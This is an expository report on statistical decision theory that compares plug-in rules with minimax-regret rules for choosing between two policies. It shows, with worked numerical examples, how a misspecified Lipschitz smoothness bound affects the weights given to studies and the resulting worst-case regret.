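# Plug-in rules and minimax-regret rules for policy choice when the smoothness bound may be wrong

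## The decision problem and the smoothness bound

Statistical decision theory studies how to choose an action using limited data. In one standard problem, a policy maker can keep an existing policy or replace it with a new one, and has some evidence about which would leave people better off. Much of that evidence usually comes from somewhere else, such as a trial in another country or the records of a neighbouring district. It is relevant to the choice only if outcomes do not change too fast from one place or group to the next. Someone therefore has to set a numerical limit on how fast outcomes can change, which is called the smoothness bound.

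A plug-in rule estimates the gain from the new policy and adopts the policy when the estimate is positive. A minimax-regret rule minimizes the worst expected loss over all the states of the world that the assumptions allow. Theorists often compare it with a plug-in rule that uses the minimax-MSE estimator, the linear estimator with the smallest worst-case mean squared error. Computing either rule then requires an assumed smoothness bound. If the bound is wrong, both rules perform worse, though not necessarily by the same amount.

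### Two policies and noisy estimates

Ishihara and Kitagawa (2026) work through a case of this kind in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*. They ask whether Japan, the United Kingdom and Peru should adopt an active labour market programme (job training, subsidised employment, help with job search). Their database has 14 randomised trials from eight other countries, but none from these three.

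Each government wants to know the welfare difference τ₀, which is the average gain from the new policy over the existing one in its own population, net of the cost per person. If a programme raises earnings by 300 and costs 200 per person, τ₀ is 100. The new policy is right when τ₀ is positive. This set-up considers only averages, and Yata (2023) points out in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* that it may leave out welfare criteria that depend on the whole distribution of outcomes across people.

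Study k reports an estimate of τₖ, the effect in the population it sampled. The standard model treats that estimate as a draw from a normal distribution with mean τₖ and a standard deviation σₖ that the policy maker knows. Normality is reasonable when each estimate averages over many people, because of the central limit theorem. In practice σₖ is not known exactly, so analysts use the reported standard error. Yata calls both assumptions restrictive, but they allow exact results when there are few studies, as is usual. With 14 trials, an approximation that is accurate only for a very large number of trials could mislead.

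A decision rule maps each possible data set to a choice, or to a probability of choosing the new policy. Most rules people use in practice give a yes or no. If a rule gives 0.7 instead, the policy maker can either choose the new policy with probability 0.7 or apply it to 70 per cent of the population. Yata shows that both interpretations lead to the same mathematical problem.

### Regret and worst-case regret

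Regret is the expected welfare lost by using a rule instead of always picking the better policy, in a given state of the world. With two policies it has a simple form:

regret = |τ₀| × probability of choosing the worse policy.

Suppose the only evidence is one study of the target population, with a standard error of 1, and the rule is to adopt the new policy when the estimate is positive. If the true welfare difference is 0.5, the estimate is negative with probability 0.31. Regret in that state is 0.5 × 0.31, or about 0.15.

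The policy maker does not know the true welfare difference, so a rule has to be judged in more than one state. In each state, regret is the welfare difference multiplied by the probability of a wrong choice. At a welfare difference of 0.1, the rule leads to the wrong choice 46 per cent of the time, but a mistake loses little welfare and regret is only 0.05. At a difference of 2, a mistake loses much more welfare but happens only about 2 per cent of the time, so regret is again 0.05. Regret peaks at 0.17, when the welfare difference is 0.752. This peak is the rule's worst-case regret, which is its largest regret over all the states that the assumptions allow.

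For comparison, suppose a policy maker adopts the new policy only if a conventional one-sided test at the 5 per cent level favours it, which here means an estimate above 1.645. This rule's worst-case regret is about 0.84, five times as large. It occurs when the new policy is better by roughly 1.45, where the test still misses the improvement more than half the time. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, reports a similar ratio from a calculation with Aleksey Tetenov. In a trial with 145 people in each arm and a yes-or-no outcome, picking the treatment with the better average had a maximum regret of 0.01, against 0.05 for the test. The test does worse because it treats the two possible mistakes very unequally, to a degree few policy makers would knowingly accept. Tetenov showed that a 5 per cent test suits a planner who weighs the regret from a mistaken adoption about 102 times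 as heavily as the regret from a missed improvement (reviewed in Opocher 2026, *Producing Policy Recommendations*).

Regret is an average over the data sets that could have been observed. A low worst-case regret is therefore a guarantee about the average performance of a procedure fixed in advance. As Opocher stresses, it does not guarantee that the recommendation from the data set actually observed will be a good one.

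Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, laid the general foundations for minimax regret by proposing to judge a rule before seeing the data, by its average performance across samples in each possible state of the world. For a decision maker with no prior probabilities over the states, Wald thought it reasonable to look at the worst state. Savage (1951) called that approach "ultrapessimistic" when it means maximising the lowest possible welfare, and the version based on regret goes back to the same article. Savage's complaint matters in policy choice because, as Manski recounts, a planner who maximises the lowest possible welfare will commonly ignore the trial data, whatever they are. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, then applied minimax regret to the choice of treatments with data from a randomised experiment. Part of that paper concerns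 how finely a planner should divide people into groups before picking a treatment for each. Finer groups fit people better but leave less data per group, which raises the question of what one group's data can contribute to a decision about another.

### Why evidence does not travel by itself

Without some restriction on how effects vary, evidence from one place can contribute nothing to a decision about another. If a trial in one town finds a gain of 3 but the effect in the next town could be any number, the next town's welfare difference is exactly as uncertain as before. Opocher describes an extreme case, which Jörg Stoye proved in 2009. If people differ on a continuous characteristic, such as age measured exactly, and there is no limit on how outcomes vary with it, practically no one in the sample shares the exact value for which the planner must decide. The exact minimax-regret rule is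 then to adopt the new policy with probability one half, whatever the sample contains. Stoye later showed that when there is a limit on how much the characteristic can matter, pooling people across its values can be optimal. Ishihara and Kitagawa reach a related conclusion for collections of studies. When nothing ties the effect in any study to the effect in the target population, every rule based on a weighted average of the estimates has infinite worst-case regret.

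The restriction that much of this literature uses is the Lipschitz class, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Give each group a position, for instance a village's score on a poverty index, or a list of a country's characteristics. The Lipschitz class with constant C contains every state of the world in which

|τₖ − τₗ| ≤ C × (distance between group k and group l), for every pair of groups.

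The smoothness bound C is the most that the effect may change per unit of distance. If the effect is a differentiable function of position, this means its slope always lies between −C and C.

The meaning of C depends on how distance is measured. Ishihara and Kitagawa measure it using the sex and age group of the people in each trial and the country's growth, unemployment and OECD membership. Unless these variables are standardised first, rescaling any of them would change what a given C permits. The meaning of C also depends on which quantity it bounds. Ishihara and Kitagawa limit how fast the policy's effect can change with distance, while Yata limits how fast the mean outcome under each policy can change. Since the effect is the difference between two such outcomes, it can change by as much as 2C per unit of distance under Yata's bound, so the same C is a looser assumption about effects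 there than in Ishihara and Kitagawa.

A straight-line or polynomial model fixes the shape of the relationship, and with enough distinct data points it determines the effect everywhere. The Lipschitz class allows any shape, including kinks, as long as it is nowhere steeper than C. It also lets outcomes rise or fall with the index. If the policy maker knows that outcomes never fall as the index rises, Yata shows how to use that knowledge. The slope then lies between 0 and C, so subtracting a line of slope C/2 leaves a function with a bound of C/2, half the original.

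### From known outcomes to an interval

The following example shows what C does. It ignores sampling noise, so the effects in the study groups are known exactly. The target group is at position 0 on some scale. Group A is at 1 and has an effect of 0.3, and group B is at −2 and has an effect of 0.8.

Suppose C is 0.2. Group A has a known effect of 0.3 and is one unit from the target, so the target's effect lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Group B has a known effect of 0.8 and is two units away, so the target's effect lies between 0.4 and 1.2. Together these leave a range of 0.4 to 0.5, which is entirely positive, so the new policy is the right choice. If C is 0.5 instead, group A gives −0.2 to 0.8, group B gives −0.2 to 1.8, and the overlap is −0.2 to 0.8. The welfare difference could then be positive or negative, even though the calculation has no sampling error. In general, the upper end of the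 interval is the smallest value of (known effect + C × distance) across the groups, and the lower end is the largest value of (known effect − C × distance).

Even unlimited data from groups A and B would leave a range of possible welfare differences. Economists call this situation partial identification and the range the identified set. A smaller C or a trial in a group closer to the target would narrow the set. Even without narrowing it, one policy can be more attractive than the other. With the interval from −0.2 to 0.8, adopting the new policy risks a loss of at most 0.2, while refusing it risks a loss of up to 0.8.

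Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, use the simplest version of the problem, with one noisy estimate of one effect μ and a target effect somewhere between μ − k and μ + k. Under the Lipschitz class, k is C times the distance. They use this version to examine a difficulty with justifying the normal model as a large-sample approximation. If samples grow while k stays fixed, the noise vanishes and only the gap between the populations remains, so there is no longer a balance between the two to study. They therefore let k shrink at the same rate as the noise, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and the normal model is then the limit. The shrinking k is a mathematical device and does not imply that populations become more alike as more people are surveyed. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend it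 for cases where the two kinds of uncertainty matter about equally. Where the data set is so large that only the gap matters, they would simply plug in the estimates.

### Maximum bias and standard deviation

When the study estimates are noisy, most rules in this field choose a policy based on the sign of a weighted average of those estimates, with weights that add up to one. This average is a linear estimator of the welfare difference, and it can be wrong because of sampling noise or bias.

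One source of error is sampling noise, which the standard deviation s measures. For independent studies, s² is the sum of each squared weight times that study's squared standard error. The other source is the difference between the study populations and the target. The maximum bias b is the largest error this difference can cause under the smoothness bound. It equals the largest value of the weighted average of the gaps τₖ − τ₀ over all states in the Lipschitz class. Ishihara and Kitagawa note that when no weight is negative, b equals C times the weighted average distance from the studies to the target. In the worst state, every study population then differs from the target by the full amount its distance allows, all in the same direction.

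So for fixed weights, b grows in proportion to C, even when some weights are negative. This is because doubling all the gaps between groups in any state that the bound C allows gives a state that the bound 2C allows, with exactly twice the bias. The standard deviation depends only on the weights and standard errors, not on C. A policy maker who changes the assumed bound but keeps the same weights therefore changes the believed bias but not the noise.

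An example with two studies is enough to show most of what follows from this. Researchers ran study 1 in the target population, but it is small, with a standard error of 1. Study 2 comes from a population at distance 1 and is more precise, with a standard error of 0.5. The policy maker gives weight v to study 2 and 1 − v to study 1. Study 1 has no bias, because its population is the target, so

b = vC and s² = (1 − v)² + 0.25v².

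| Weight on study 2 (v) | Standard deviation (s) | Maximum bias (b) if C = 0.5 | Maximum bias (b) if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Noise falls as v rises to 0.8 and increases after that, while bias increases throughout. The policy maker therefore has no reason to choose v above 0.8, whatever they believe about C. Below 0.8, raising v reduces noise but adds bias, and C determines how much bias it adds.

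The welfare difference is point identified in this example, because enough data from study 1 would reveal it, however large C is. With study 2 alone, it would be only partially identified, since even unlimited data would leave an interval extending C on either side of the effect in study 2's population.

Regret depends on the choice of v. Suppose the welfare difference is 0.5. Using study 1 alone gives a regret of 0.15, as before. Equal weights reduce it to 0.09 if the two populations have the same effect, because the average is less noisy. But if C is 1, the effect in study 2's population could be as low as −0.5. In that case the weighted average centres on zero, so the rule picks the wrong policy half the time and regret is 0.25.

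### The assumed bound and the true bound

The policy maker needs a value of C, called the assumed bound, to build either kind of rule. The true bound is the smallest value of C that holds, and the policy maker does not know it.

An assumed bound that is too small leaves out possible states of the world. If the weights are again equal, the assumed bound is 0.5 and the true bound is 1, then at a welfare difference of 0.5 the policy maker calculates that the effect in study 2's population is at least 0 and that regret is at most 0.16. The true maximum regret at that welfare difference is 0.25. The error does no harm if the study populations turn out to be alike, but 0.16 is still not a valid upper limit on regret. The weights are also likely to be wrong, because a policy maker who underestimates the bias will tend to give study 2 too much weight.

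An assumed bound that is too large allows states that cannot occur. The calculated guarantee still holds, because the maximum over this larger set is at least as high as the maximum over the possible states. But the larger bound can lead to worse weights. Someone who fears a large bias may drop study 2 entirely and accept a standard deviation of 1, when keeping study 2 could have reduced it to 0.56 with a tolerable bias.

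Manski's general principle is to evaluate a rule over the states of the world that are really possible, not the simplified set its designer assumed. A rule built with an assumed smoothness bound should therefore be judged by its worst-case regret under the true bound. The natural comparison is with the benchmark rule, the minimax-regret rule that a policy maker would have built knowing the true bound. No rule built on a mistaken bound can have a lower worst-case regret than the benchmark, and the difference between the two is the extra worst-case regret caused by the mistake.

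## The case for acting on the best estimate of welfare

Under a plug-in rule, an analyst estimates the welfare difference as accurately as the data allow, and the policy maker then acts as if the estimate were correct. When the estimate has no bias, the policy maker should also ignore its uncertainty under the minimax-regret criterion, even though an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 1 then leads to the same choice as an estimate of 3.

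### Estimates without bias

Suppose the policy maker has one unbiased, normally distributed estimate of τ₀, with standard deviation s, and τ₀ could be any number. *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (Hirano and Porter, 2009) showed that adopting the new policy when the estimate is positive minimises worst-case regret among all rules, including randomised ones.

The proof, which Hirano and Porter had set out in a 2006 working paper, starts by narrowing the search to cut-off rules, under which the policy maker adopts when the estimate exceeds some number c. For any other rule, there is a c at which both rules lead to adoption equally often when τ₀ is zero. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, the cut-off rule with that c leads to adoption at least as often as the other rule when τ₀ is positive, and at most as often when τ₀ is negative. The cut-off rule's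 regret is therefore no higher than the other rule's in any state.

The best choice of the cut-off c is zero. Raising it above zero prevents some harmful adoptions but causes more missed improvements, which then determine the worst case. With a standard deviation of 1, moving the cut-off from zero to 0.5 raises worst-case regret from 0.17 to 0.31. A negative cut-off of the same size raises it by the same amount, because it allows more harmful adoptions.

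The standard error does not affect this choice of cut-off, because noise is equally likely to push the estimate up or down. It does affect worst-case regret, which is 0.17 times s, so an estimator with 20 per cent more noise has 20 per cent more worst-case regret. Better decisions in this setting therefore require a better estimator. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, derived exact solutions for normal, yes-or-no and bounded outcomes, including solutions for planners who weigh the two kinds of mistake unequally. For such planners, zero is no longer the best cut-off. In some problems where the data identify the welfare difference, the minimax-regret rule is essentially unique and never randomises, as Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye note in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023).

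Real data are rarely exactly normal, and Hirano and Porter's main result is about large samples. If τ₀ is fixed at a value other than zero, every sensible rule eventually picks the right policy as the sample grows, which leaves nothing to compare. They therefore let the welfare difference shrink towards zero in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so that the choice stays hard. In the limit, the problem becomes the normal one above, and the best rule is to act on the sign of an efficient estimate, meaning one with the smallest possible large-sample variance. The result requires little knowledge of how outcomes are distributed. For example, it covers the rule Manski studied in 2004, which gives each group the treatment with the better average outcome in the sample. Masten (2023) proved a similar result for a choice among many treatments.

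The theorem mainly requires that the data reveal τ₀ as the sample grows and that the estimate become approximately normal. Its worst case is local, covering only states in which the two policies are nearly equally good. Hirano and Porter warn that the best rule in this local sense may differ from the best rule over all states.

The result also depends on averaging regret across samples. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) considers a planner who minimises average squared regret instead, and who therefore also cares how much regret varies between samples. Such a planner should give the new policy to a fraction of people that varies smoothly with the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error.

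### The Bayesian argument and some practical ones

A Bayesian reaches a sign rule more directly. The expected gain from adopting the policy is the posterior mean of τ₀, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities given the data. Keeping the old policy gains zero, so the policy maker should adopt the new one when the posterior mean is positive. Ishihara and Kitagawa show that this holds for any prior, and the argument does not require point identification. In Hirano and Porter's large-sample limit, the Bayesian and minimax-regret solutions are the same rule, according to the summary in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024). So when the data identify the welfare difference and the sample is large, a policy maker can act without choosing between the two approaches.

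Plug-in rules are also convenient, because the person who produces an estimate is usually not the person who uses it. Opocher found that 321 of 471 empirical articles in journals of the American Economic Association made at least one policy recommendation. The readers of such articles face different costs. If a programme costs 200 per person in one country and 250 in another, each government can subtract its own cost from the same estimate of the gain in earnings. A minimax-regret rule based on a weighted average also allows this, because its weights do not depend on the cost, but those weights are chosen only to limit the regret of a yes-or-no choice. A finance ministry that also wants to forecast tax receipts needs to know how large the gain is, and an accurate estimate is more useful for that purpose.

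A rule based on the sign of an estimate never requires the policy maker to choose at random. Ishihara and Kitagawa count this as an advantage, because officials find all-or-nothing policies easier to administer and everyone in the target population receives the same treatment. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) call the same feature restrictive, because it rules out giving different treatments to people who look identical in the data.

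### The minimax-MSE estimator

Hirano and Porter's theorem tells the policy maker to act on an efficient estimate. When evidence comes from several populations it is less clear which estimate is best, because the more precise studies may also be the more biased ones. The usual measure of accuracy is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. For a weighted average of study estimates, with weights wₖ that add up to one, the error has two parts:

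error = sum of wₖ × (sampling error of study k) + sum of wₖ × (τₖ − τ₀).

The first sum is noise with variance s². The second is bias, which cannot exceed b in size under the smoothness bound. The largest possible mean squared error is therefore b² + s², and the minimax-MSE estimator uses the weights that minimise it. If the weights did not add to one, the error would also contain a multiple of τ₀, which could be arbitrarily large. Ishihara and Kitagawa note that the minimax-MSE weights correspond to those David Donoho derived in 1994.

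Under the Lipschitz class none of the minimax-MSE weights is negative, so b equals C times the weighted average distance to the target. Setting the derivatives of b² + s² to zero then gives

wₖ = (λ − C × b × dₖ) / σₖ², or zero if this is negative.

Here dₖ is the distance from study k to the target, σₖ is the study's standard error, and λ is the number that makes the weights add up to one. Among equally precise studies, the weight falls linearly with distance until it reaches zero, and it stays at zero for more distant studies. A larger C tends to shorten the distance at which the weight reaches zero.

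In the earlier two-study example, where v is the weight on study 2, the more precise study from outside the target population, the quantity to minimise is

b² + s² = v²C² + (1 − v)² + 0.25v².

Its derivative with respect to v is 2vC² − 2(1 − v) + 0.5v, which is zero when

v = 1 / (1.25 + C²).

| Smoothness bound (C) | Weight on study 2 (v) | Maximum bias (b) | Standard deviation (s) | Square root of b² + s² |
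|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Study 1 alone would have a root mean squared error of 1 whatever C is, so adding study 2 always improves accuracy, though by less as C rises. The bound can also change the decision. Suppose study 1 reports −0.3 and study 2 reports 0.3. With C = 0.5, the weighted average is 0.10 and the policy maker adopts the new policy, but with C = 1, it is −0.03 and the policy maker keeps the old one.

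A Bayesian with no prior view about τ₀ would arrive at the same weights by treating the difference between the two populations as normal, with mean zero and standard deviation C. Study 2 then measures τ₀ with variance 0.25 + C², and weighting each study by the inverse of its variance again gives v = 1/(1.25 + C²). So in this example the minimax-MSE plug-in rule is also a Bayes rule, and C measures how different the Bayesian expects the populations to be.

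The prior matters more when study 2 is the only evidence, because the data then contain no information about the difference between the populations. A Bayesian who expects the effect to be 0.2 higher in study 2's population than in the target will adopt only if study 2's estimate exceeds 0.2, however large the study is. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, raise this objection to Bayesian rules in general. Under partial identification, the data never update part of the prior, so the decision depends on that part even in huge samples.

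Hirano and Porter's exact result implies that acting on the sign of the minimax-MSE estimator is exactly minimax-regret at the two extremes of C, the bound on the difference between the populations. When C is zero, both studies measure the same effect, and the estimator is the most precise combination of the two. When C is infinite, the estimator uses study 1 alone. For values in between, the estimator accepts some bias to reduce noise, and the exact result does not apply.

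The large-sample result still applies, because the weight on study 2 falls towards zero as both studies grow. That is little help to a policy maker who used study 2 because study 1 was small. Ishihara and Kitagawa say that the minimax-MSE rule is not generally optimal for the planner's objective, and in their simulations its worst-case regret is up to about 40 per cent above the minimum.

### Three procedures called plug-in

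Economists use the term "plug-in" for at least three procedures. So far in this report, it has meant choosing a policy by the sign of a point estimate of the welfare difference, such as the minimax-MSE estimate.

Manski's "as-if" optimisation is broader. The policy maker decides what to do as if the estimates of the quantities that data can reveal were their true values. When the data reveal only the effects in other populations, this means computing the identified set from the estimates. If the set runs from a negative number L to a positive number U, adopting the policy risks a loss of up to −L and refusing it risks a loss of up to U, so the policy maker adopts if U is larger than −L.

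Analysts also fit a parametric model, such as a straight line or a polynomial, to the study effects and use it to predict the effect for the target group. The policy maker then adopts the policy if the predicted effect is positive.

These procedures can lead to different choices even with the same data. Suppose the target is at position 0 and C is 0.4. Group A is at position 1 with an effect of −0.1, and group B is at −2 with an effect of 0.9. The samples are so large that noise is negligible. Group A's result implies a target effect between −0.5 and 0.3, and group B's implies one between 0.1 and 1.7. The identified set is therefore 0.1 to 0.3, so the new policy is certainly better. As-if optimisation leads to adoption, and so does a straight line through the two points, which predicts 0.23. But with negligible noise, the minimax-MSE estimator minimises bias alone and puts all its weight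 on group A, the nearer group. Its estimate is −0.1, so the policy maker wrongly keeps the old policy.

The minimax-MSE estimator fails here because its weights are fixed in advance and cannot adjust to the unusually large effect in group B. Weighted averages in general have this weakness. Ishihara and Kitagawa find that when noise vanishes, their minimax-regret weighted average can also lead to a different choice from the one based on the identified set.

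The straight line gives the right answer in this case, but it can give the wrong one when the true relationship isn't linear. Dominitz and Manski study this problem in a medical setting, where a clinician predicts each patient's probability of illness and treats those above a threshold. If the prediction model is correct and the threshold is optimal, worst-case regret falls to zero as the sample grows. Worst-case regret commonly stays positive if the model is misspecified.

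Dominitz and Manski computed the regret of several models for a patient characteristic with four possible values. When risk could vary with the characteristic in any way, the misspecified models (including linear and logit models) did far worse than the correct one. When risk could only rise with the characteristic, the misspecified models' worst-case regret in very large samples was often close to zero, provided the thresholds were well chosen. Dominitz and Manski stress that their problem has a different mathematical structure from the one with normal estimates, so their results do not measure the regret from using a polynomial here. But the results support using an estimator that allows for any shape within a smoothness bound, as the minimax-MSE estimator does.

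### Objections to as-if optimisation

Some of the evidence against plug-in rules is numerical. Manski's *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice with Focus on Personalized Medicine* uses maximum regret to evaluate as-if optimisation with estimated illness probabilities, for a clinician choosing between surveillance and aggressive treatment. Christensen and colleagues cite this work and the 2021 version of Manski's *Econometrics for Decision Making* as showing that plug-in rules may perform poorly in finite samples. These calculations prove that poor performance is possible in the cases Manski computed, but not how often it happens in other problems.

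Christensen and colleagues instead offer a general proof, but it relies on a different criterion. In the *Review of Economic Studies* version, they describe this criterion as a minimax approach to what the data cannot identify, combined with average risk for what the data can identify.

A policy maker who knew the effects in the study populations would also know the interval from L to U, and would pick the choice with the smaller maximum regret over that interval. In practice the policy maker has only estimates of the effects, so the choice varies from sample to sample. Christensen and colleagues average the maximum regret of the choice across samples and subtract the maximum regret that a policy maker who knew the effects would face. They multiply the difference by the square root of the sample size so that it does not vanish as the sample grows. They then add up the results over all study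 effects close to some starting value, giving each the same weight.

The criterion of Christensen and colleagues differs from worst-case regret. If the welfare difference lies between −0.2 and 0.8 and a rule leads to adoption in half of all samples, worst-case regret is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, reached when the difference is 0.8. Their criterion instead assigns a regret of 0.2 to every sample that leads to adoption and 0.8 to every other sample, for an average of 0.5. In effect, it allows the true welfare difference to depend on which policy the sample led the policy maker to choose. Tossing a coin cannot help under this criterion, because the average of two maximum regrets is never below the smaller one.

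The best rule by this standard averages each of the two maximum regrets over many plausible sets of study effects, then compares the averages. The policy maker can generate these sets with the bootstrap, which re-estimates the effects on resampled data, or by drawing from a posterior distribution. As-if optimisation compares the maximum regrets only once, at the estimated effects. In large samples the two rules agree if the maximum regrets change smoothly with the study effects. They also agree when the data identify the welfare difference, because both then reduce to the sign rule.

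They can disagree at kinks, which a smoothness bound creates because L is the largest of several numbers and U is the smallest. For instance, if two studies imply the same value of L, with independent standard errors of 1, averaging over plausible effects raises L by 0.56. Christensen and colleagues prove that, apart from certain ties, any rule that behaves differently from theirs in large samples does strictly worse under their criterion.

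They illustrate the difference by using the 14 job-training trials to decide whether to offer a programme to young people in Germany in 2010. They had to raise C from 0.025 to 0.25 because the trials contradicted one another at the smaller value, leaving the interval empty. For young women, both rules recommended the programme. For young men, L was −0.319 based on a trial in the United States and −0.330 based on one in Brazil, while the average standard error across the trials was 0.034. Because the two values were so close, averaging raised L enough to reverse the decision. As-if optimisation recommended against the programme, while the rule of Christensen and colleagues recommended it.

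The proof applies to as-if optimisation with an estimated identified set, and it does not rank a weighted average such as the minimax-MSE estimate by worst-case regret. Even for as-if optimisation, the averaging can be questioned. The larger of two noisy estimates already tends to exceed the larger of the two true effects, and averaging over plausible effects pushes L up further. Averaging is optimal when all nearby values of the study effects count equally, but a policy maker who cares about the worst of them need not weight them equally. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that different criteria generally lead to different decisions when there are kinks, and they prefer theirs partly because taking the maximum over nearby values is computationally intractable in most applications.

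Montiel Olea and colleagues would still use as-if optimisation when the data set is so large that only partial identification matters. The worst-case regret of many rules then converges to the same limit, so the minimax-regret criterion no longer ranks one above another. This is consistent with the theorem of Christensen and colleagues, who compare differences in regret that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size and can be real but too small to matter.

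As-if optimisation can also do well when noise is not negligible. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* gives an example in which the policy maker estimates the identified set and, if it contains zero, adopts the policy with probability U/(U − L). This rule is not minimax-regret, but its worst-case regret is only slightly above the minimum.

The German example fits the large-sample case fairly well, because the standard errors are small compared with the interval. The disagreement over young men also involves little welfare by the standard of Christensen and colleagues. A small correction to L reversed the decision, so the estimated maximum regrets of the two choices must have been nearly equal.

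## The case for minimising worst-case regret

Analysts choose the minimax-MSE estimator for its accuracy, but the policy maker uses only its sign. An error in the estimate therefore reduces welfare only if it gets the sign wrong, and the loss is then the size of the true welfare difference. Suppose the true difference is 2. An estimate of 5 has a squared error of 9, yet it leads to the right choice and no welfare is lost. An estimate of −0.1 has a squared error of only 4.41, but it leads the policy maker to reject the new policy and lose the whole gain of 2. If the true difference is 0.1, an estimate of −0.1 still leads to the wrong choice, but the loss is only 0.1.

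Supporters of minimax regret choose the weights on the studies to minimise expected welfare loss in the worst state. Ishihara and Kitagawa justify this criterion on the grounds that it needs no prior, which researchers often cannot form credibly, and that it counts missed improvements as well as harmful adoptions. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, a paper for a 2025 conference in Chicago, adopts the same criterion because credible research usually only partially identifies the effects in the populations that matter for policy. Opocher suggests reading worst-case regret as the largest compensation bill a policy maker could expect if they had to compensate people for every wrong choice.

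When the welfare difference is partially identified, discarding dominated rules does not narrow the choice, so a policy maker needs a stronger criterion, such as minimising worst-case regret. A rule is dominated if some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. With a single unbiased normal estimate, discarding dominated rules leaves only cut-off rules, but *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves that under partial identification no rule is dominated. Take study effects that are compatible with both a positive and a negative welfare difference. A dominating rule would have to adopt the new policy at least as often as the rule it dominates, in case the difference is positive, and at most as often, in case it is negative. The two rules would therefore adopt equally often for all such study effects, and with normal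 estimates that makes them the same rule.

### From a weighted average to its worst-case regret

Ishihara and Kitagawa use the maximum bias b and standard deviation s of a weighted average to derive the worst-case regret of any rule that acts on the average's sign. Φ(x) denotes the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and t denotes the true welfare difference.

The weighted average is normal, with standard deviation s and a mean equal to the weighted average of the true study effects. If t is positive, the policy maker errs when the weighted average comes out negative, so

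regret = t × Φ(−mean / s).

Because the weights add up to one, the mean equals t plus the weighted average of the gaps τₖ − t. That second term is the bias, and it can be as low as −b. In the least favourable state with welfare difference t, the mean is therefore t − b, and

regret = t × Φ((b − t) / s).

Negative welfare differences give the same values with the signs reversed, so it is enough to look for the worst t among the positive ones. Measuring t in standard deviations then takes s outside the maximum:

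worst-case regret = s × η(b/s), where η(a) is the largest value of t × Φ(a − t) over all t ≥ 0.

| Bias in standard deviations (a) | η(a) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.05 |

With no bias, the formula gives the familiar 0.17 times s. The function η is increasing and convex, so each further unit of bias adds more to worst-case regret than the one before. The first half standard deviation of bias adds 0.14, and the next adds 0.20.

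The formula also extends the earlier result about cut-offs to biased studies. Ishihara and Kitagawa show that moving the cut-off away from zero by c has the same effect on worst-case regret as adding c to the maximum bias, so zero remains the best cut-off even when the studies come from other populations.

The derivation requires the set of allowed states to be symmetric and invariant. Symmetry means that if a set of effects is allowed, the same effects with every sign reversed are also allowed. Invariance means that adding the same constant to every effect, in the target and the studies alike, gives another allowed state. The Lipschitz class meets both conditions because it restricts only the differences between effects. Symmetry lets the analyst ignore negative values of t, and invariance ensures that b is the same for every t.

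Either condition can fail in practice. Symmetry fails if a government is certain that a training programme cannot lower earnings. Invariance fails if the outcome is a yes or no, such as having a job, because effects must then lie between −1 and 1. Ishihara and Kitagawa argue that this failure of invariance matters little when the standard errors and the allowed gaps are small compared with that range, because the worst state is then unlikely to be an extreme one. Without the two conditions, the maximum bias can vary with t, and the analyst has to search for the worst t again for every set of weights. The computation is simple when both conditions hold, since under the Lipschitz class a linear programme gives b and a standard optimiser then finds the best weights. Ishihara and Kitagawa report that this is quick even with more than 100 studies.

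### The weights in the two-study example

In the two-study example, v is the weight on study 2, which is more precise but comes from outside the target population. Substituting b = vC and s² = (1 − v)² + 0.25v² into s × η(b/s) gives the following values.

| Weight on study 2 (v) | Worst-case regret if C = 0.5 | Worst-case regret if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.2 | 0.161 | 0.188 |
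| 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| 0.5 | 0.164 | 0.257 |
| 0.8 | 0.206 | 0.412 |

When C is 0.5, worst-case regret is lowest at a v of about 0.33, where b is 0.17 and s is 0.69. This is only about 7 per cent lower than the worst-case regret from using study 1 alone, even though study 2 has half study 1's standard error. The weights can still change the decision. With estimates of −0.3 from study 1 and 0.3 from study 2, the weighted average is −0.10 and the policy maker keeps the existing policy, whereas the minimax-MSE rule led to adoption at the same bound.

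When C is 1, the best choice is v = 0, so the policy maker should disregard study 2. To see why, start from study 1 alone, where the worst welfare difference is 0.752. Moving a small weight v to study 2 adds vC to the bias and lowers the standard deviation from 1 to about 1 − v. At the worst welfare difference, the probability of a mistake becomes approximately

Φ(−0.752 + v × (C − 0.752)).

A little weight on study 2 therefore helps only if C is below 0.752. The best weight is 0.8 when C is 0 and noise is the only source of error. It falls to 0.62 at C = 0.25 and 0.33 at C = 0.5, and is zero for C of 0.752 or more. The minimax-MSE weight, which comes from a criterion that penalises bias less, shrinks as C grows but never reaches zero.

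### The minimum over all rules

Those weights give the best rule among those based on the sign of a weighted average. A policy maker could use the same data in other ways, for instance by giving study 2 less weight whenever the two estimates disagree. Yata solves the problem over all decision rules and finds that a sign rule is still optimal when the identified set is small enough relative to the noise. In the proof, Yata identifies the states in which no rule can do well.

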